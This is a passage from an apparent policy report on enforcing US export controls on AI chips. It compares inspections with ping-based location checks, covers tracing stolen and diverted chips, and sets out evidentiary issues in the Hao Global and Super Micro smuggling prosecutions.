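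Fixed cameras could watch a site between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage, each in view of another so that any tampering would be filmed. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks, so a cheater would have to fake several systems at once. This much equipment probably makes sense only at very large or very suspicious sites.

A video walkthrough needs almost no equipment and suits a first follow-up. An auditor could ask to see 14 servers in an afternoon, which would be enough to catch a site that had lost a fifth of its chips, unless the staff managed to fake the video.

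Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET most about whether owners should return chips for inspection. A returned chip is stronger evidence than a video because an official can examine the chip itself. But the official has to know what a genuine chip looks like, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and BIS could lend owners replacement chips while it examined theirs. CSET objects to mail-in inspections on security grounds, and a signed reply from the returned chip would address much of that concern.

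Return requests work best with small samples. Requesting 59 chips at $30,000 each would mean shipping almost $1.8 million of hardware. A sample of seven would cost the owner little and would be enough to detect the loss if a third of the chips were gone.

### Visits or pings

CSET recommends ping-based verification (PLV) for routine checks and physical inspections for investigating leads, based partly on simulations. According to Tavenner, its researchers ran more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than PLV in any of them.

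In a simulation like this, the assumptions matter more than the number of scenarios. The simulation takes a range for each input, such as the cost of a visit, and tries many combinations, so even ten million runs won't correct a wrong range.

An invented example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose each site should have 1,000 chips and smugglers have emptied 2% of the sites. A visit costs $20,000 and always reveals the loss. PLV flags 90% of the emptied sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and BIS visits every flagged site. PLV costs $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the range Avellar and Grunewald give for a network of landmark servers.

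| Cost per diverted chip found | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visit every site once a year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| PLV, then visit flagged sites | $1,400 to $7,000 | $170 to $730 |

With 100 sites, visiting all of them is cheaper than PLV, because the landmark network costs the same however few chips it checks. With 1,000 sites, PLV is much cheaper. CSET's scenarios presumably involved more sites, more expensive visits or cheaper landmarks than the 100-site case. Those assumptions seem reasonable for a worldwide system, and CSET says that PLV's advantage grows as companies deploy more chips.

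The comparison also favors visits because it assumes only one per site each year. Visiting 1,000 sites every week would cost about $1 billion a year, while landmarks can repeat their checks for almost nothing. But PLV can't check a warehouse full of crates, so the cheapest system will always need some visits.

The cost of PLV is uncertain. IAPS originally estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same research, give that amount for developing the firmware alone and add the landmark network as an annual cost. The IAPS estimate presumably leaves out a network on that scale. With 500 landmarks, the annual cost would be $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark. Neither estimate includes a chip registry or the staff to investigate flags, which could easily cost more than the landmarks.

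### Staff, auditors or rewards

The Commerce Department wants nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 per post, so a year of the landmark network would cost as much as 5 to 26 new posts. The network seems worth that price even for a short-staffed agency, as long as BIS can also afford staff to act on the results.

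Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties from BIS cases came to about $324 million in 2025, so they would have to rise by almost half to cover the $152 million. That is possible, since BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million in a single case in early 2026. But a few cases against large companies bring in most of the money. In 2025, a settlement with the design software firm Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. A shell company that has resold its servers and closed its bank account may never pay anything. The better reason to hire agents is that they can stop smuggling networks, even if fines don't cover the cost.

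New agents also take time to produce results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says a case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure, and BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the audit period. It is unclear how many people BIS needs. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time.

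Private auditors could take over much of the routine chip counting, though they couldn't make arrests. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside firms to inspect sites, review paperwork and run video walkthroughs. No such accreditation exists yet. If chip owners or exporters paid the fees, BIS could cover many more sites without hiring, and its own officers could concentrate on the suspicious ones.

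An auditor who wants to keep a client may be reluctant to report problems. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, drawing the samples, and re-inspecting some sites at random soon after the auditor leaves. By the same sampling formula, 29 repeat visits would have a 95% chance of catching at least one incorrect report if the auditor had wrongly passed 10% of its sites and the chips were still missing.

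The whistleblower rewards that CNAS has proposed would come out of penalties, so the government would pay little unless a tip led to one. A 20% reward on a penalty the size of Cadence's would be $19 million. An employee can also tell BIS what the managers knew and where the chips went, which inspectors would need months to work out, if they ever did. But a front company with no money can't pay a penalty, so an employee who reported it would take a serious risk for no reward. A guaranteed minimum payment would give that employee a better reason to report.

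The next few million dollars would probably be best spent on the landmark network, and on software and analysts to rank its flags using trade and ownership records. The inspector general's audit found specialists searching millions of records by hand, and additional agents would still depend on those specialists to choose which sites to inspect. Once the ranking works, extra officers overseas should be much more useful, because they will make fewer trips to compliant data centres that were flagged because of a broken firewall.

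## Tracing stolen and missing chips

If inspectors find that chips are missing, investigators have to find out where they went. An owner whose chips were stolen wants them back and will help the police, but a buyer who has diverted chips will keep quiet or lie, so investigators have to start that search without a loss report.

### Searching for a stolen consignment

In an invented example, a truck leaves a server builder's warehouse in San Jose at 9 a.m. on a Monday for a data centre in Dallas. It carries 40 servers containing 320 chips in total, and it never arrives.

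The police can't start looking for missing chips until somebody reports the loss. The Oakland theft wasn't reported for two weeks, which is more than enough time to fly servers to China.

The builder then gives the police the identifiers of all 40 servers and 320 chips, taken from a chip registry or its own shipping records. Officers who find Nvidia servers in a warehouse need this list to tell easily whether they are the stolen ones. They can check a server against it in a minute, unless somebody has changed the labels.

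The last confirmed location and time determine how far the truck could have gone:

search radius = speed × time since the last confirmed location

If the last record is the warehouse's gate log and the builder notices the loss 24 hours later, a truck averaging 80 km/h could be up to 1,920 km away. A circle with that radius covers the whole western United States and part of Mexico. If the trailer had a GPS unit that reported every 15 minutes until the thieves tore it off, police who reacted at once could start by searching within about 20 km of the last reported position.

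Custody records from around that time may show who took the truck. The warehouse might have the driver's licence, the pickup booking and camera footage of the number plate. But the names may be false. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an April 2026 FBI warning that criminals were impersonating legitimate businesses online to hijack freight. David Warrick, an executive at the risk management firm Overhaul, told Rogelberg that theft rings also have people among the drivers and warehouse operators, so the police would want to know who had seen the delivery schedule.

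After that, the police may have to wait. The registry can mark all 320 chips as stolen, but a chip can't answer a signal while it's in a crate. If, two months later, one of them replies to a landmark server in Los Angeles within 1 ms, it must be within 100 km of that server, an area that could contain thousands of buildings. The chip's network address would help more, because the police could ask the internet provider which customer was using it. If the customer had hidden the address behind a relay, the police would know only that the chip was within 100 km of the server.

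A chip can also appear in paperwork, for example when someone sends it in for repair or pledges it as collateral for a loan, as Shanghai Shuoyao did with its rack.

If the police have an address in the United States, they can apply for a search warrant. If a chip replies from Vietnam, they have to ask the Vietnamese authorities for help. If no chip ever replies or appears in a document, they can trace the chips only as far as the custody records go.

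### Documented thefts

There is no public evidence that location signals from the chips themselves have helped solve a theft. GPS units on trailers have been used in some cargo theft cases, with mixed results.

In July 2025 a thief waited until the last worker had left a warehouse in Reno, Nevada, then hitched a trailer to his truck and drove away within 14 minutes. The trailer held an estimated $9.5 million of Apple products and $6 million of AMD computer chips, according to the journalist Todd C. Frankel. It had a GPS tracker, which a detective later found in the dirt near Interstate 80 with its wires dangling. Two weeks after the theft, investigators found the empty trailer about 280 miles away in California.

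Investigators in Cook County, Illinois, had more success tracing ordinary goods. In December 2025, they followed a trailer's GPS signal to a warehouse in Oak Forest, according to CDLLife's *Illinois sheriff follows stolen cargo trailer's GPS tracker to warehouse*. The Target products they were looking for weren't there, but they saw pallets of other goods that appeared to be stolen and returned with a search warrant. Ping-based verification couldn't have led them to the specific warehouse.

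The same sheriff's office recovered about $1 million of data centre equipment from a truck yard near Chicago in June 2026. Thieves had taken it in Jacksonville, Florida. According to Tom's Hardware, the yard's owner linked the equipment to a trailer of stolen copper wire, saying the same driver had dropped off the equipment a week before the trailer.

The clearest AI hardware theft to lead to charges happened in Burlingame, California, in December 2024. Burglars took $7 million of Nvidia chips from a warehouse the day before they were due at a Super Micro facility in San Jose. By November 2025 police had arrested six men, whom prosecutors also accuse of stealing nearly $200,000 of Nvidia chips in Fremont. The thieves seemed to know delivery schedules well, according to SFist (2025).

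Inside help would also make trackers easier to defeat, because a driver who is in on the theft may well know where the GPS unit is. In 2026 thieves staged crashes to attack trucks, at least one of which was carrying "AI hardware". Three cargo security specialists told reporters that the drivers may have been involved, though TechSpot describes the cases as unresolved. A second tracker, hidden deep in the cargo without the driver's knowledge, would probably help a robbed owner more than any check that works only once the chips are switched on.

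### Trackers in suspicious shipments

A buyer who diverts chips might falsely report them stolen to explain why they are gone. To avoid relying on the buyer's word, US authorities have sometimes hidden trackers in shipments before they leave.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that US authorities put location trackers in some chip shipments, in a story that Maritime Professional ran as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Reuters's sources said that authorities do this only for selected shipments under investigation. BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. People in the supply chain said the trackers are usually in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves, perhaps so that a smuggler who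 found the large ones would stop looking.

Reuters couldn't establish how often authorities use trackers against chip smugglers or when they began. Its supply-chain sources didn't know who installed the devices or where along the route. Dell said it wasn't aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*.

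A tracker has its own power and transmitter, so it can work while the chips are still in a crate. If a shipment declared for Malaysia continues to Hong Kong, BIS could find out within hours and may still have time to ask a carrier or customs service to stop it. A location check might not reveal a problem until weeks after the chips should have been installed.

But a tracker reveals only its own location. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely search diverted servers for trackers. The Justice Department accuses two people of exporting chips illegally through their California company, ALX Solutions. According to an affidavit about them, a co-conspirator told one of them to look carefully for a tracker on some H200 servers. A smuggler who finds a tracker can destroy it or put it on another truck. Even so, if the tracker goes silent, its last reading may show where somebody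 opened the crate, and BIS could start asking questions there.

Batteries run down and metal containers can block signals, so trackers are unlikely to follow chips for years. Trackers could follow the chips during shipping, and ping-based checks could locate them once they are running. A smuggler who removes the tracker and then keeps the chips off the internet would evade both.

### How investigators traced Hao Global's chips

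Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston shell company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who have both pleaded not guilty.

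The $160 million order covered many more chips than are believed to have reached China. Hsu initially agreed to buy just over 7,000 chips from Lenovo for that sum, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, says 1,776 are believed to have reached China, about a quarter of the order.

In the first deal, in October 2024, Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company collected the baseboards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

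In January 2025 he ordered another 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. This time he told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand, although Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, had paid the deposit. BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta in February. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

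Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York City, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels from a fake brand, SANDKYAN. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the BIS agent's affidavit against Gong, quotes from the workers' group chat, whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One member asked for measurements so that two stickers would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark.

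The investigation then moved quickly because people gave agents information. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the affidavit against Yuan, says that agents received information about the pallets around 10 May 2025. That day they interviewed a representative of the company storing them and learned that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse, with 26 more on the way. Two days later an undercover agent spoke in Mandarin with one of the workers, who said he was changing the labels for "export purposes". On 13 May BIS took away goods worth about $30 million.

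Agents used paperwork to reconstruct earlier shipments. The shipping company that normally received the relabelled pallets had been filing exports of "adapters" to Canada since March and leaving the export classification blank. The seller named on the filings had an address at a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of it. One bill of lading, for three pallets of "adapter groups", listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient. Agents concluded that the pallets had held Nvidia chips and gone to Hong Kong, but never saw inside the boxes.

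The smugglers were also searching for the chips, which they thought the undercover agent had stolen. According to O'Neill, members of a group chat asked one of the workers for surveillance footage, number plates and details of the drivers. The group had a detailed inventory of what was missing. A lawyer sent a demand letter to the warehouse owner, but the group offered the agent $1 million for the goods rather than report a theft to the police. Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to check the chips against the inventory. The group paid, and when three trucks came for the chips the next morning, BIS detained everything.

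An informant at Yuan's company in Virginia led agents to another 85 chips, all A100s. He sent the agents photographs of the boxes and the bill of lading. They then tracked the shipment to New Jersey, though Fox doesn't explain how. By then the boxes were labeled as "contactor controllers". The paperwork first listed Germany as the destination, then Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment two days before its flight.

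### What location data would have added

Neither Fox nor O'Neill mentions any location data from the chips. Such data would have helped most with the first shipment, which reached Hong Kong without much trouble.

If Hsu had been required to register a site for those chips and have them answering signals within 30 days, BIS might have noticed something was wrong before he placed his next order. Counting from the end of November, the deadline would have passed on 30 December. With a one-week grace period, BIS would have received about 480 flags, all for one new customer, on 6 January. Hsu paid the deposit for the next order on 17 January. But if the rules had let him declare an installation date 90 days away, the flags would have come in March, after the Atlanta seizure.

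This assumes that the registry included domestic sales. Hsu bought the first batch as an American customer for an American user, so a registry of only declared exports would not have listed those chips. Smugglers could exploit that gap by buying all their chips inside the United States.

The hardware would have been a problem too, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't use attestation on H100s or H200s.

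Location checks wouldn't have found the boxed chips in New Jersey, but attestation could have helped after the seizure. BIS couldn't determine the part number or model of 23 of the baseboards because of the altered labels. Changing a label doesn't change the secret key inside a chip, so agents could have switched on any chips with usable keys and looked up their original buyers in the registry, even where the paperwork was missing or false.

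One pallet contained an invoice for 100 H200s bought by an Australian company for delivery to Australia. If the registry had listed those chips in Australia, BIS could have asked the company why they were in New Jersey. That might have shown that the company was another front, or a legitimate business whose name the smugglers had used.

### Why diverted chips rarely come back

All the seizures described in the Hao Global court records took place inside the United States. BIS could stop the goods at a warehouse or before a flight because it had authority there. Once chips are in China, American officers can't enter a data centre and take them.

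China has little reason to help recover the chips. Reselling controlled chips isn't illegal there, so Chinese police who seized diverted chips would be enforcing an American rule that Beijing opposes. A theft victim would have a better argument, since theft is a crime in both countries. But the current holder may have bought the chips through several dealers and claim not to have known they were stolen. The owner would need serial numbers, proof of ownership and an address, and even then the local authorities might do nothing.

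Location data will rarely provide a chip's exact address, since even a fast reply only places the chip within a wide circle. Investigators could combine the circle with procurement records, loan documents or an informant's description to identify a site, but those sources might be enough on their own. Locating the chips also wouldn't let BIS disable them, as the proposed Chip Security Act wouldn't require a kill switch.

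Recovery is more realistic in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore, whose authorities may cooperate, but BIS would have to move fast. If a group of chips disappears from a site in Johor, Malaysian customs might find them if BIS asks it to look for a specific list of servers at the airport that evening. If the chips are flagged only after two weeks of missed checks, the servers will probably be gone.

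### Stopping the next shipment

Even if diverted chips are never recovered, BIS can use them to trace their suppliers. With one chip's identifier, BIS could look up the last recorded owner in the registry, then identify the seller and every other chip that owner had bought. It could then check those chips, ask sellers to hold the owner's pending orders, and look for other buyers with the same directors, address or freight forwarder.

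In the Hao Global case, stopping every shipment after the first might have kept about 1,300 of the 1,776 chips counted by Epoch AI, or almost three-quarters, out of China. This assumes that the count includes all 480 chips in the first shipment.

Tracing chips quickly matters because successful smugglers tend to order again. If a smuggler sends 500 chips a month, tracing the first batch in two months instead of eight would stop 3,000 chips from being smuggled. It would also make suppliers more cautious about similar customers.

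But tracing a shipment doesn't by itself stop the buyer from getting more chips. BIS detained Hao Global's chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and according to Fox the company was arranging to collect more from the same supplier on 14 March. Agents may have let the purchases continue to learn more about the network. If they didn't intend that, a simple warning to Lenovo would have helped more than better location data.

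Blocking one buyer wouldn't have ended the scheme either, because the 85 A100s came from a retailer in Massachusetts through a company in Singapore, not from Hao Global. Agents linked these chips to the wider network partly because a packing list had the same Colorado address as the shipments to Canada. A chip registry would have revealed the Singapore company, but BIS would still have needed the packing list to link it to the network.

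For stolen chips, the same registry search ends with the victim. Investigators would have to check custody records from the day of the theft and trace whoever sold the chips afterwards. A shared list of stolen chips' identifiers could make the chips harder to sell if data centres and repair shops checked it before accepting used hardware. It would do less to discourage a buyer in China who already expects no help from Nvidia, which says it doesn't support or repair restricted products.

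## What a location finding proves

Suppose BIS gets the best result ping-based verification could produce. A B200 that the chip registry lists in Johor sends a correctly signed reply to a trusted landmark in Shanghai within 2 ms, so the chip must be within 200 km of the landmark. BIS would know the chip was in the wrong place, but not whom to penalise. The owner in Johor might have smuggled it, sold it to somebody who did, or lost it to thieves.

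### What a case has to show

BIS or prosecutors have to connect a particular chip to a place and a date, show that no authorisation covered it there, and identify somebody responsible. In criminal cases and some civil ones, they also have to show what that person knew.

| What the case must show | What location data adds | What has to supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It was this chip | A signature made with the chip's secret key | Factory and server builder's records |
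| It was in this place | A maximum distance from a landmark | An inspection, shipping papers or a document naming the site |
| It was there at this time | The time of each reply | Carrier records and delivery receipts |
| Nobody had authorised it | Nothing | Licence files and the rules in force on that date |
| This person was responsible | At most, a link to the registered owner | Contracts, payments and company records |
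| This person knew | Very little, unless somebody told them about a flag | Messages, false documents and witnesses |

Even the first row takes several steps to prove. The signature identifies a key, the factory's records match the key to a serial number, the builder's records match the serial number to a server, and an invoice matches the server to a buyer. A mistake at any step could lead BIS to accuse the wrong company, so a prosecutor would want a witness or a reliable record for each step.

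Location data can also leave the date of export uncertain. Suppose a chip last replied from Johor on 3 May, and a loan document lists it in Shanghai on 20 June. It crossed the border sometime in those 48 days. If the licence rules changed on 1 June, the location data wouldn't show whether the old or new rules applied. Weekly checks would help, because a missing reply on 10 May would suggest the chip left before then. But the owner might just have unplugged it that week, and an air waybill dated 5 May would be much better evidence of when it left.

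Prosecutors can sometimes win a conspiracy case without locating the chips, because the charge concerns an agreement to break the law. They don't need to trace every server, and sometimes they can win even if no server left the country. A location check can't flag chips that a smuggler is still trying to buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, to ship to China through Thailand.

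### Civil and criminal liability

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for civil and criminal penalties. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that exported a chip without a required licence even if the company didn't know it needed one. In 1993, a federal appeals court accepted this approach under an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the larger of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so it would be $20 million for a $10 million shipment.

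For a criminal conviction, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years.

The "knowledge" standard for companies that sold a chip before someone else diverted it falls between these two. The export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone ignores facts they know or avoids learning others.

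Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sends ten servers to Shanghai, honestly believing that it doesn't need a licence. The reseller could still face a civil penalty. The distributor that sold it the servers probably wouldn't, unless it chose not to ask about warning signs, such as a delivery address at a freight company. There would be a much stronger case for prosecuting an employee who covered up Nvidia's labels to get the servers through customs.

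The same sales can lead to both criminal and civil penalties. Between 2001 and 2003, Super Micro sold computer equipment that reached Iran through a distributor in Dubai. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid a $150,000 criminal fine (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). It also paid civil penalties of $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury Department. BIS said in its charging document that a senior sales director "knew of, or had reason to know" about the embargo.

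Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can act on its own to impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller, whereas a criminal case needs an indictment and usually extradition. If a company is in a country that won't extradite its managers, a civil penalty or a ban on further purchases may be the only realistic sanction.

BIS can also act before it has proved a past violation. It can deny a company's export privileges for up to 180 days, and renew the order, if that is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. Location data could be especially useful here. If 1,000 of a customer's chips had stopped reporting their location and the customer had just ordered 1,000 more, BIS would have a good reason to look for the other evidence it needs for an order.

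### When a flag should make a seller ask questions

A location flag could count as a warning sign that obliges a seller to inquire. If Nvidia learned that a customer's chips had never replied to location checks and shipped that customer another order without asking why, the flags would be evidence that it had ignored the risk.

How much a flag counts toward a seller's knowledge depends on the false-alarm rate. At the 3% rate used earlier, 30 silent chips in a shipment of 1,000 wouldn't put the seller on notice. If 900 are silent and the customer's internet provider reports no outage, the seller would struggle to claim that it had no reason to worry.

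The seller should then ask for evidence the customer can't easily fake, such as signed replies from a random sample of chips. A letter saying the chips are in storage wouldn't be enough. The seller should also keep a record of its questions and the customer's answers. If the customer lied convincingly, those records would help show that the seller had inquired properly, and they would be evidence against the customer.

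Some companies may choose not to collect location data because they might later have to explain every flag they receive. The rule against deliberately avoiding information discourages this, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a company that declines to install an optional monitoring tool.

### Location data in court

Many flags that are useful for choosing inspections would be weak evidence in court. In the earlier example with a 3% false-alarm rate, only 38% of flagged chips had been diverted. That wouldn't meet even the civil standard, under which BIS must show that a violation is more likely than not. In the example with grouped shipments, 64% of the silent shipments had been diverted. That is above half, but it describes silent shipments in general, and a judge would want evidence about the particular shipment.

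Prosecutors could not rely on a presumption that an owner has diverted any chip that doesn't report its location. In a criminal trial, the government has to prove every element of the crime, and the defendant doesn't have to explain anything.

A fast, signed reply is much stronger evidence, but it will help defendants more often than prosecutors because there are so few trusted landmarks near chips in China. An owner accused of selling its chips in March could use fast replies from April to show that the chips were still in Malaysia.

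When prosecutors rely on a location measurement, they will probably need an expert to explain it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires them to show that the expert more likely than not used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the judge can consider whether the method has been tested, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

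In ping-based verification, the basic distance formula is easy to defend because it depends only on the speed of light. Tighter limits from calibration are harder to defend because roughly one measurement in 20 could produce a circle too small to include the chip's true location. There are also few published tests or error rates. An expert should start with the formula's limit and present any tighter one as an estimate.

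The record of each measurement should include the random challenge, the signed reply, the send and receive times, the landmark's position and the software version. It should also include the slower replies, because if one reply out of 20 took 2 ms and the rest took 40 ms, the defence would want to know whether the fast one was a timing error.

Small clock errors usually won't matter. An error of 0.1 ms changes the distance limit by 10 km, so the chip in the opening example would be within 210 km of the Shanghai landmark instead of 200 km. But near Hanoi, where the border is only 130 km away, a 10 km error could determine whether the limit extends past the border. A wrong landmark position could cause a much larger error, so the operator should have somebody independent confirm each landmark's position and regularly test its clock.

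The government also has to show that nobody has changed the records. A common method is to give each record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing an old record would then make the later codes wrong. If the operator sent the latest code to an outside organisation every day, it couldn't recalculate the codes to hide a change. The codes wouldn't, however, correct a record that was wrong to begin with.

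The federal rules of evidence let a qualified person certify records that an electronic system produced, so the landmark's operator may not have to testify just to authenticate them. The defendant can still challenge what the records mean, but a defence expert would need the raw timings, the calibration data and the software's source code to do that properly. BIS may want to keep the landmarks' addresses secret so that smugglers can't attack the landmarks, but a judge could let the defence's expert see the addresses under a confidentiality order.

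The expert probably couldn't repeat the measurement, because by the time of a trial the chip might be switched off or in another city. So BIS should confirm an important result at once, using landmarks run by a different organisation. It should also keep the records for many years, because the general federal time limit for bringing a case is five years and a trial can come much later.

### The Super Micro indictment

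In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Many went from the US to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence for this. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How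 prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI points out that this is the only amount the indictment explicitly places in China, although the indictment also says that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would have bought about 16,000.

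Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. They put holds on shipments and began an audit in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor for it, and the defendants allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Sun allegedly planned to use about 100 workers, forklift operators and a shuttle bus to fill Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas. Gerut reports that Sun told Liaw the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly away at entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

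BIS sent its own inspector in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the inspector as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

### What location checks would have revealed

No suitable system existed at the time. If one had, and Company-1 had faced the same deadline as in the Hao Global example, it would have had 30 days to get its chips responding to signals, plus a week's grace. If the last of the $510 million in servers had reached Company-1 on 15 May 2025, the grace period would have ended on 21 June. The system would then have flagged roughly 16,000 chips to BIS, two months before the August audit and almost six months before BIS's own inspection.

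BIS might have found out much sooner. Super Micro's sales to Company-1 totaled $99.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, or about 3,200 chips at the same average price. If half of them had gone to China, BIS would have had about 1,600 flags by early August 2024, when Company-1 had made at most about 4% of its eventual $2.5 billion in purchases. This only illustrates how valuable an early warning could be, because it is unclear how many of those early chips the defendants allegedly diverted.

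As with Hao Global's chips, Fleet Intelligence couldn't have used attestation on these early chips because they would have been older than Blackwell. The B200s in the 2025 shipments would have been better suited to it.

Company-1 could also have tried to get around the deadline by saying that the servers were in storage. It had warehouses to show inspectors and, allegedly, false leases for the data centres where the servers would eventually go. If the rules had allowed that explanation, the flags might not have appeared for months.

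Attestation during the inspections would have removed that excuse. A replica can carry a real serial number, but it can't sign a message with a key inside a chip in China. If all 2,107 units had been replicas, switching on any one of them would have exposed the scheme. If half had been real, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including a replica. If the warehouse didn't have enough power to run an AI server, the inspectors could have taken the sample to a data centre.

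The flags wouldn't have shown that the chips were in China. Super Micro's shipping records, Company-1's payments, and testimony from the logistics company that repacked the servers would have been better evidence of where they went.

Location checks also would not have shown what Liaw knew, which prosecutors rely heavily on his messages to prove. In January 2025 he allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" New export restrictions were due to start on that date, so a defence lawyer could argue that he was only hurrying lawful sales to beat the deadline. The later messages seem harder to explain. In March the executive sent him an article about alleged chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders.

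On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, which adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao and alleges that the diversions were partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Flags on those servers would have led BIS to the Japanese company, whereas the text message, if it is genuine, identifies Megaspeed as the buyer.

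Somebody would also have had to act on the flags. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to remove holds that Super Micro's compliance staff had imposed. The two men might have tried to explain away location flags too. That risk would be smaller if BIS received the flags directly.

### Where the case stands

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware. The judge set his trial for 2 November 2026, then moved it to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena. Liaw's lawyer told the court that the company's response could include documents that help the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

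Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, which a jury will have to decide. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and the Associated Press reports that Shao is believed to be in China.

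Super Micro isn't a defendant. It has dismissed some employees for breaking company policies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenaed it, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan have separately indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents for illegal server exports. The nine reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026, quoting Ars Technica).

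### Owners and remote users

Location checks are designed to detect chips crossing a border, as the Super Micro servers allegedly did. The checks are much less useful for determining who owns or uses chips that have not moved.

In November 2026 CBS News reported on Chinese-owned buyers in California. A sale between two companies in California generally isn't an export, so it doesn't need an export licence, although a seller can still be liable if it knows that the buyer plans to smuggle the chips out. If a Chinese-owned buyer installed its chips in Los Angeles, a nearby landmark would confirm that they were there, just as it would if an American company owned them. If the buyer sent the chips to Malaysia, it could need a licence because its parent is Chinese, and BIS would need ownership records to know that.

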